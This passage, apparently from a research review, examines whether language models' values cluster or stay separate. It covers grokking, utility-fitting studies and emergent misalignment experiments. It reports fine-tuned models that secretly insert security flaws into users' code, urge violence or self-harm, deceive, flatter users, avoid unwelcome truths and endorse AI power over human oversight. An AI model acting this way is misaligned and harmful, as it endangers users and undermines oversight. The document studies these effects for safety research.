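This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments. As Li and his co-authors acknowledge, a low error on a text doesn't mean the model has stored it, because the model may be combining things it learned elsewhere. They also sorted test questions by when the model began answering them consistently, which makes a sharp rise in accuracy within each group likely whatever the cause. The delay is more convincing in their unsorted results.

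Limited capacity may have an effect similar to weight decay. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that memorization increased with the amount of data up to a point and then decreased, presumably because general knowledge replaced details of individual texts.

### From sums to values

In the analogy, each pair of numbers corresponds to a situation, and each sum to the action a system favours there. A list of unrelated values is like the table, because it has a separate tendency for each kind of situation, while a shared principle, such as concern for everyone the system's actions affect, is like the rule. If grokking also happens with values, training on enough of them should replace the list with the principle. Untrained values should then improve together, possibly long after the training scores have stopped rising.

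Modular addition has three features that help this happen, and values in language models share them only in part.

First, modular addition has a compact rule that is exactly right. Human values may not have one, since people's judgements conflict and include many exceptions. Even when a short formula exists, a network may not learn it. Power and colleagues' networks never generalized on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the available training time, even with 95% of the table. But their networks did learn to divide when the second number was odd and subtract when it was even, so a network can learn a rule with a systematic exception. Training could also find a compact rule that is the wrong one. "Say what the raters approve of" might fit the training conversations as well as "be honest" does, and if the network can implement it more efficiently, the efficiency theory predicts that training will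 favour it.

Second, the training examples covered 30% of all possible cases, and no developer can cover close to 30% of the situations a language model might face. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because the critical size in Varma and colleagues' theory is a number of examples, not a share of all possible cases. Developers have plenty of examples of common values such as honesty, but far fewer that show, for instance, how to treat a dying patient's last wishes.

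Third, the pressure against memorizing was strong. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, weight decay alone would have shrunk every weight by 0.1% per step. In a 1,000-step fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, it would shrink the weights by only about 0.1% in total, so it could hardly consolidate anything. Weight decay has far longer to work in pretraining, and the other causes of grokking might operate in either stage.

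### Whether any values have consolidated

No study seems to have shown a language model replacing a list of values with a shared principle in this way. Liu and colleagues came close in one respect when they trained models on 49 separate values, since training on one value often changed others. But they compared models only before and after training, so their results can't show whether the values consolidated late or were connected all along.

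In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of pretraining a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, simple classifiers learned to detect six moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty, from the model's internal activity. Each classifier relies on one direction in that activity. The average cosine between these directions, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, rose from 0.06 to 0.34 in the first 5,000 steps, then slowly fell to 0.29.

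This is almost the reverse of grokking, because the themes quickly became related and then became slightly less so. However, a model can recognise a text about loyalty without being loyal, and the themes might still have merged after step 36,000. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moral themes had separate directions after pretraining, and that later training changed these directions selectively.

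Stating a general rule may be a more practical way to teach it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to box its final answers to mathematics questions. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training response also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised it, to 62.5%, so the stated rule can't account for the whole increase. The researchers can't explain the neutral sentence's effect.

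The model trained on examples alone may not have memorized anything. It could have learned "box answers in mathematics", which is also a compact rule and fits the training data perfectly. So a value can stay narrow without being memorized.

### Rare values as exceptions

The efficiency theory implies that rare or lightly trained values may remain separate exceptions. Suppose again that a shared principle requires 1,000 units and each memorized example requires 1. Memorizing ten values with 200 examples each would take 2,000 units, so the principle is more efficient for the group, although memorizing any one of the values would take only 200. Add an eleventh value with 20 examples. If the principle already gives the right actions in those examples, the new value requires no extra units and joins the cluster. If it gives the wrong actions, memorizing the 20 examples as exceptions takes far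 fewer units than learning a new principle.

So a rare value is an exception only if it also conflicts with what the model would do anyway, or at least doesn't follow from it. Testers could learn little about such a value from the model's honesty or kindness elsewhere, so they would have to test it directly. Some exceptions are desirable. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) cites earlier results that models need to memorize rare examples to predict as well as possible when the data contain many unusual cases.

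Values added late in training can be fragile. de la Fuente and Conmy found that further training on harmless examples could erase a model's trained good behavior while leaving its abilities intact. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters acquired compassion for animals in an earlier stage of training. Training for helpfulness then weakened that compassion, but training on coding didn't.

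These losses resemble ungrokking, but they could be ordinary forgetting, since the later training in both studies used new examples. To tell the two apart, researchers could train a model on many related values, then continue training on the original examples for only a few of those values. If the omitted values disappeared together once the number of examples fell below a threshold, that would be good evidence that a shared principle had supported them. An abrupt change in behavior during fine-tuning wouldn't be enough evidence, because a model can switch suddenly between two habits even if neither is a general rule.

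## Measured preferences of language models

Researchers can also look for value clusters in trained language models by having them choose between outcomes many thousands of times and studying the pattern of choices. The best-known work of this kind found that the choices are highly consistent. Fewer studies have tested the separate question of whether the values behind those choices are clustered.

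### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options because some models favour one letter. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about a sample they expected to be informative. They tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models.

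To turn the choices into numbers, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist who proposed the idea in 1927. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

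Suppose a system picks the fall in poverty over the kayak in 84 of 100 questions, and the kayak over a government shutdown in 84 of 100. If we set every variance to 0.5, the square root is 1. Since Φ(1) is 0.84, the means in each pair must be 1 apart. Only the differences matter, so we can give the shutdown a utility of 0, the kayak 1 and the fall in poverty 2. We didn't use the third pair to set these utilities, but they imply that the system should pick the fall in poverty over the shutdown with probability Φ(2), or about 98%. If it does, one scale describes its choices well. If it usually picks the shutdown, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of utilities can fit all three pairs.

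### Consistency in larger and newer models

Mazeika and co-authors first tested completeness, or having a definite preference between any two outcomes. More capable models chose more decisively, and changing the order of the options affected them less. They then tested transitivity by counting cycles in the models' preferences. A system that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples of outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The fitted utilities predicted unseen choices more accurately as models grew. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

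Newer models are also consistent by these measures. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven recent models, using outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 combinations of model and subject.

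*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to teaching. The study turned each of 48 principles rated by experts into three scenarios: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that violates it. GPT-5.1 then compared all 10,296 pairs of scenarios ten times each. Its choices contained no cycles in 99.78% of the sampled triples, and the utilities matched 92.79% of the choices. Many pairs set good teaching against bad, which makes a consistent ranking easier. But GPT-5.1 also took definite positions on matters that divided the experts, such as how far an AI tutor should respond to a learner's emotions.

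These choices had no consequences for the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they picked. When the tasks were to answer questions from Quora, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

### Why consistency and agreement are not clusters

A good Thurstonian fit doesn't show whether a system's values are related. The model has a separate mean for each outcome and nothing that links the means. A system whose values are independent random numbers can still be perfectly consistent, and the model fits it as well as one whose values cluster.

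Mazeika and his colleagues also found that simple linear formulas could recover utilities from the internal activity of large models. This is evidence that similar outcomes get similar values only if the formula also works for outcomes not used to fit it. A model's activity at one layer consists of thousands of numbers, enough for a linear formula to fit even random utilities for 500 outcomes.

Agreement between models does not establish clusters either. Mazeika et al. found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which they call utility convergence. Suppose that a model's utility for an outcome is the sum of a part shared by all models, which has a standard deviation of 2 across outcomes, and an individual part, which is drawn independently for each model and outcome with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two models across outcomes is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.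 Yet in this example, a model that values honesty more than other models do is no more likely to put a high value on safety.

Real models agree to about this degree. In the study by Wang and her co-authors, the median rank correlation between two models' preferences over types of question was about 0.79, and correlations for job tasks were mostly around 0.5 to 0.6. Agreement of this size is therefore possible without any clusters.

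Agreement between language models' preferences counts against the exchangeable distributions used in some arguments about shutdown. These distributions favour no outcome in advance, so two systems drawn independently should have uncorrelated utilities on average. Language models clearly favour the same outcomes, but they are hardly independent draws because they learn from much of the same text.

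### Whether one outcome's value predicts another's

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed set of choices and that the real test is whether the values extend to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote six variants of each to form a seven-step ladder. The feature that makes the outcome attractive grows stronger with each step. A ladder about medicine might run from slightly easing a disease to curing it. They compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model that values the feature should choose the ladder's outcome at least as often at each step as at the step below.

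On average, only 59.5% of the curves rose or stayed level at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. Yet when the models compared two steps from the same ladder, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, with and without reasoning.

This standard is strict, because one small dip makes a curve fail, though it does allow flat curves to pass. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of passing curves but the lowest share with a statistically significant upward trend (58.0%).

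A test of prediction gave a more favourable result. The researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons, using the step on the ladder and the identity of the other outcome to predict the model's choice. They then paired unseen trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome with unseen trials in which it didn't. The formula gave the ladder's outcome a higher probability of being chosen in the first trial of the pair 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when the steps were shuffled. So the value of an outcome helps predict the value of a stronger version of it, which wouldn't happen if the values were assigned independently.

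Wang and colleagues found that a looser similarity between questions also predicts which ones models choose. They labelled 514 questions by features such as how unwelcome an honest answer would be. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that called for an unwelcome truth. The average effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise identical one only about one time in seven. A tester who saw a model avoid several of these questions could predict that it would avoid others on different subjects.

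These patterns connect outcomes of the same kind, so they don't show that honesty goes with safety.

### Correlations across models

Researchers need many different models to find out whether values go together. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people, on topics including personality, values, emotion and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

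The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. If the 45 scores had been independent, the first component among 50 models would have accounted for about 8%, so independent assignment describes these answers very poorly.

However, the component isn't a general tendency to have good values. Models with high scores more readily claimed feelings and bodily sensations, and were less inclined to give socially desirable answers. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical person would, the models differed less from one another on many of the items behind the component. A model trained to deny having feelings will give unusual answers to questionnaires on empathy, anxiety and mindfulness. Those answers are correlated because they share one habit of self-description, which may have little to do with how the model treats users.

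The questionnaires are meant to measure many separate traits in people, so a single component of this kind would be a strange result in a human sample. Plisiecki and his co-authors suspect that it comes from post-training, when developers teach models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. But GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from the same company, scored very differently on it, so developers don't seem to aim for it deliberately.

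Other studies have found patterns closer to human ones. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five value factors from what models write. The correlations between the factors fit a circle, with related values close together and conflicting ones opposite, as psychologists find in people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models placed less value on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. Those changes occurred together, but models from the same developer also resembled one another, so the developers' choices may explain the pattern.

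Instructing a model to change one value can shift others. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) prompted models to accept or reject a moral theory and then gave them a political questionnaire. The models' political positions mostly shifted in the same directions as the differences between groups of 30 people. People who mostly gave utilitarian answers, which judge acts by their consequences, were less libertarian on social questions than those who mostly rejected them (−2.37 against −4.23, where lower is more libertarian). People who mostly gave deontological answers, which judge acts by duties and rules, were more libertarian on social questions than those who mostly rejected them.

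Even in people, values are sometimes too weakly correlated to predict one from another. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) sorted 65 countries into groups using six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and tolerance of uncertainty, once with survey data from people and once with answers from models told to represent each country. For both people and models, groups based on only a few dimensions matched those based on all six barely better than chance.

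Models may also differ too little for correlations between values to show up. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 3,000 everyday dilemmas in which each possible action expressed one of ten basic values. The correlation between any two models' value profiles was between 0.99 and 1.00, while between pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. With so little variation between models, it is hard to tell whether one value goes with another. The agreement could also mean that some of the actions were better advice, since the average human profile had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the models.

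Larger comparisons have also found that models are unusually uniform. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. For 11 of 21 representative models, a single model's answers varied less across many prompts than people's answers varied within any one country. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) found that when models were asked to imitate particular people, the simulated participants always covered a narrower range of preferences than the people they stood for, and the simulated participants' political divisions changed with the prompt.

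### Wording, order and the option to be neutral

All of these results depend on how researchers word and format their questions. When Khan and her colleagues reversed the order of the answers to survey questions, or asked for a number instead of words, the responses often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes work in which political answers became statistically random after researchers corrected for the position of the options. Asking for amounts instead of choices doesn't solve the problem. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models with several kinds of numerical question, and switching between kinds sometimes reversed which of two offers a model preferred.

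Mazeika and co-authors varied the prompts they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, including by using seven languages, typing errors, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated computer code before the question. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Mazeika and co-authors think that a model that always answers "A", whatever the order of the options, is expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and this made the utilities much better at predicting other choices.

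That is a good reply for their average results, but order effects may still exaggerate the trend towards consistency. When Wang and co-authors excluded the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for the Quora questions. For job tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

The option to be neutral matters most for the more alarming findings. Mazeika and his colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and her colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries but let it answer "no preference", and it gave that answer for every pair. When they removed the option, unequal preferences came back.

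One argument for forced choices is that an indifferent model should split its choices evenly once the order of the options is balanced, so a consistent lean is a real tendency even if the model doesn't express it when it can abstain. The more useful measurement depends on whether the system can abstain in practice. A system that allocates scarce medicines can't always abstain, but a chatbot that discusses the value of lives usually can. For studying which values occur together, a lean that disappears when the model can abstain is weak evidence about the model's other values.

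### Choices and conduct

Stated choices may also be a poor guide to what a model does. In the study by Huang and co-authors, the values that models claimed in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values expressed in their choices in the dilemmas. The correlation for people was 0.41, so people show this gap too.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences can motivate a model. They asked models to write essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won. The outcome ranked either high or low in the model's own utilities. Judges who didn't know which outcome the work was for preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

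Neither disbelief in the sponsor nor the models already doing their best explains all the results. The models' work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so the promises had some effect. Telling the models how important it was to do well improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so they had room to improve.

Still, a preference can guide what a model chooses without affecting how hard it works. Wang's models chose mostly consistently even though they had to start the tasks they picked. Together, the two studies suggest that utilities can predict which option a model will take, but they provide less evidence about how it will act when nobody offers it a choice.

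### Shared training text

Mazeika and his colleagues suggest that models converge because they learn from overlapping text. That text also records which human attitudes go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), GPT-4o reproduced the correlations between people's attitudes even on quite dissimilar subjects. When Mazeika's team had a Llama model answer as American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A network could therefore learn human value clusters from its training text, even if its inductive bias did not group values together.

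Pretraining text can't easily account for all of these findings. Wang and her colleagues found that models avoid tedious tasks and prefer abstract reflection to practical questions, although developers train them to be useful assistants. The researchers had no pretrained models to compare, so they can't say at which stage these preferences arose. The main component in the questionnaire study combines a willingness to claim feelings with less socially desirable answers, which Plisiecki and his co-authors wouldn't expect in people. Simply copying human attitudes would not produce this combination, but training after pretraining might.

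## Fine-tuning on one kind of bad conduct

Comparing finished models can't show whether a pattern comes from a tendency of networks or from developers' choices, so researchers also train a model on one kind of conduct and check what else changes. The best-known such experiment began by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

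### The insecure-code experiment

The training set contained 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each one, a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary of the study for journalists, GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. The researchers then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would wish for or what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), some of these answers called for wiping out humanity, while others recommended violent ways to get money fast or urged users to electrocute themselves.

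The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the better guide to how a model would answer questions that weren't chosen for their answers.

Two control experiments narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose.

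The second control matters most because both sets of training examples teach the model to write the same flawed code. In one set the user asks for that code, and in the other the assistant sabotages the user by supplying it without disclosing the flaws.

This makes the experiment a test of whether values occur together. The researchers trained one trait, a readiness to give unsuspecting users flawed code, and measured others. Nothing in the coding tasks rewards a model for recommending violence. If values were assigned independently, answers about violence should have changed for the better as often as for the worse. We can't tell from the experiment whether the link comes from the network or from the text it learned from. Nature published a later version of the study in January 2026, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) says that further work is needed to explain the effect.

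Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models, using Betley's code and eight questions. GPT-4o judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores are better:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code | Secure minus insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
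| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

The first Qwen model fell 11 points after fine-tuning on secure code alone, so part of its decline comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The last column removes that part. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge after training on insecure code, which is evidence against the idea that the training had simply damaged them.

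### How often the result repeats

Schreiber and Goldstein found a smaller effect in their own attempt on GPT-4o. On the eight questions, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.2% after secure code. The average score after insecure code was 84.1, compared with 67.7 in Costa and Vicente's study. Both studies found the effect, but its size evidently depends on details of training and judging.

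They also trained 12 open-weight models, nearly all of them with two random seeds, and had them finish 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". When trained on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence by ending the friendship, but when trained on insecure code, it described tracking the person down with a gun. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did significantly worse with both seeds than the versions trained on secure code. Three more models did so with one seed, a result similar to that of the maze agents whose preferred colour depended on chance.

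Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity across 13 models, including GPT-4o, but a few large models account for most of it.

Training on bad advice can also cause misalignment beyond the subject of the training data, even in small models. Edward Turner and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The resulting "model organisms" misbehave more often than models trained on code, and their answers are more coherent, which makes them easier to interpret. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used the same three datasets on a model with only 3 billion parameters. On 168 questions outside the training subject, it gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after training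 on the medical data, 34.5% after the financial data and 27.3% after the sports data.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 got worse on the unfinished sentences. This result is less impressive than it sounds because some of those sentences are about human safety, which is close to what a model learns to disregard from the training data.

The timing of misalignment also differed. Models trained on insecure code had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint before they became significantly misaligned, while models trained on medical advice became misaligned after learning less than 40%. So a model can acquire the trained trait well before other traits appear, at least when they are very different from it. But a model that wasn't significantly misaligned could still have changed slightly, and stopping training early didn't work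 in every case.

### Response length and the recovery that wasn't

A cluster of bad traits would be less worrying if a little good data could remove it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe financial advice, then on the risky advice again. The first phase produced broad misalignment, as in earlier work. In the second phase, about 40 examples of safe advice removed most of it. The model then stayed well behaved through the third phase, despite the risky advice.

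The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the third phase made the model misaligned again. They also found no sudden change in the weights that reliably coincided with the change in behaviour, although Turner's team had reported one.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier authors claimed. Their results support that conclusion for recovery but not for the initial spread, which appeared before the model had seen any of the long, safe answers. Their work is still a useful warning for anyone comparing datasets, because a difference in length or style can look like a difference in values.

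### Which kinds of bad conduct rise together

A single misalignment rate can't show how large the cluster is. Even in the replication on GPT-4o, the damage was uneven. Fine-tuning on insecure code rather than secure code lowered the score for "What is your wish?" by 32.1 points and the score for a user who feels bored by 2.6. Accuracy on a deception test fell from 50.0% to 26.9%, but the refusal rate for openly harmful requests fell only from 99.0% to 98.1%.

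Across the open-weight models trained on code, misalignment and untruthfulness were only weakly associated. Of 23 combinations of model and seed, 7 became significantly misaligned and 13 became significantly less truthful, including 5 that became both. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 4 (7 × 13/23) to become both.

In the most detailed comparison, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, which included wrong advice on several subjects, insecure code, wrong mathematics and openly evil answers. They then measured eight kinds of bad conduct with 3,202 test items. For each dataset, they left out items on its subject and any kind of bad conduct it taught directly.

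They scored each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse, so a model that lies in 70% of cases before training and 82% afterwards has a shift of 12/30, or 0.4. They also trained control models, almost always on the same questions with good answers. The averages were as follows:

| Kind of conduct | Shift after bad data | Shift after control data | Correlation with overall shift |
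|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 | 0.65 |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.90 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Abusive content | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Dangerous content | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.59 |

Anti-human sentiment here means agreeing with statements that favour AI power or oppose human oversight. It rose about as much as discrimination did, although the two seem to have little in common.

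Loss of ability explains little of the shift. The models trained on bad data lost an average of 1.4 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, while the controls gained 0.1. Ministral-3-14B may be the exception, because it had the largest shift and also lost 6.7 points.

To measure how closely the eight kinds moved together, the researchers subtracted each dataset's average profile and looked for principal components in what remained. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variation and raised all eight kinds at once. The second, with 9.8%, was mostly deception, and the third, with 4.1%, was mostly help with weapons. The effective number of independent dimensions, which is 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variation, was 1.63. It would be 8 for eight unrelated kinds of equal importance, and it was 7.38 for shuffled data.

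This looks like one large cluster with two partial outsiders, but the 77.5% probably overstates how closely the kinds are linked. The subtraction leaves the differences between models trained on the same data, and fine-tuning changes some models far more than others. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. A model that barely responds to training will score near zero on all eight kinds, while one that responds strongly will score high on many. This would produce a large first component even if the training affected each kind through a separate mechanism.

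A fairer test compares fine-tuned models that are equally misaligned overall, and it shows that they can still misbehave in quite different ways. Among 1,317 pairs with identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of conduct. Deception was the largest difference in 63% of those pairs, and discrimination in 21%.

Deception and weapons, the two outsiders, were also the hardest kinds to measure. Two judge models scored all the answers, and the researchers checked those scores against human labels, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement averaged about 0.6 across the eight kinds, but it was only 0.44 and 0.36 for deception and 0.30 for both judges on weapons. Noisy scores weaken correlations, so deception may belong to the cluster more than the table suggests. These checks are rough because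 they used only about 22 answers per kind.

Even forms of the same kind of bad conduct can increase by very different amounts. Sycophancy rose by 0.25 on questions where a model could tailor its political answers to the user, but by only 0.005 when the user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the model was sure.

### Much of the spread stays close to the training data

Medical and financial conversations differ in subject, but both involve a person asking for open-ended advice. If the bad conduct spreads mostly to other conversations of that kind, the model may have learned "give bad advice" rather than a broad set of bad values.

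Li and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Before any harmful training, they recorded the model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts. They measured each test prompt's distance from the average training example by the angle between the two. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was only −0.07.

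The result fits wide-network theory, which predicts that training on one input should affect another more if the network represents the two as similar. It is also useful in practice, because the distances are available before anyone trains the model. However, two of the researchers' choices inflated the correlation. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, so predictions for a single prompt would be worse. They also reported the layer that gave the best result.

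For the three advice datasets, the nearest prompts tended to be the most open-ended, which supports the suspicion about advice. To test the role of format directly, the researchers presented the same content both as a request for advice and as a coding task. Bad medical advice, for example, became a function that returned the bad advice. The coding versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average, so what a model learns from bad content depends heavily on its format.

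But advice can't be the whole explanation. For insecure code, open-ended prompts weren't much closer to the training data, and harm still declined with distance from that data. Many of Domingues and colleagues' test items aren't requests for advice either. Their discrimination items describe two people, leave out the facts needed to judge between them and ask a question that invites a stereotype. Models trained on insecure code shifted by 0.18 on these items, even though they gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. The harm does spread across formats, but it gets weaker.

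### A common direction inside the models

Similar behaviour could come from similar internal changes or from different ones. To find out, researchers average a model's internal activity over its misaligned answers and subtract the average over its good answers. This gives a direction in the space of possible activity, which they can remove while the model runs to see whether it behaves better.

Suppose the activity at some point is (5, 10) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The activity extends 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11 units along the direction. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activity leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along the direction. In a real model, the activity and the direction each consist of thousands of numbers.

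*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how models trained on different narrow datasets ended up with nearly the same direction, and how removing it at every layer cut one model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. However, all of those models started from the same released model, which could explain much of the agreement.

The changes may also involve some of the same parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, by how far each one pushed the model in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five after fine-tuning on each of the three kinds of bad advice. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average. Heads just below the layer that the researchers measured may have had an advantage, but even if only the 96 heads in the six layers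 below it could reach the top five, the expected number would be 0.014.

They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

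The heads clearly matter, though this test used only nine prompts, and a good deal of misalignment remained in the medical model.

All three datasets consist of advice, and the common direction largely disappears when the comparison includes code. Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Even the advice and coding versions of the same medical content had a cosine of only 0.46. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

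This method has not found a single internal mechanism behind all bad conduct. Training on bad advice seems to change a model in much the same way across different subjects, while training on insecure code produces some of the same behaviour through a different internal change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers a simple reason why either change would spread. The shifts in the models' activity on training prompts could be used to reconstruct the shifts on unrelated prompts reasonably well, which suggests that the models had not learned to limit the new behaviour to prompts like those in training. Little in narrow training data would teach them that limit, just as nothing taught the CoinRun agents to distinguish the coin from the end of the level until a few levels placed the two apart.

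### The newest models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old, so the evidence about current systems comes mainly from open-weight models. The two most recent ones that Domingues and colleagues tested changed least. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but this may be because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of only 0.08. Its shift for deception was 0.43 and no other kind exceeded 0.07, so the cluster had nearly shrunk to a single trait.

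Newer models may still be susceptible to the effect. Qwen3.5-397B is fairly recent too, and fine-tuning on insecure code lowered its score by 30 points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility among their eight models. However, they trained each model only once on each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much results can change with a second seed.

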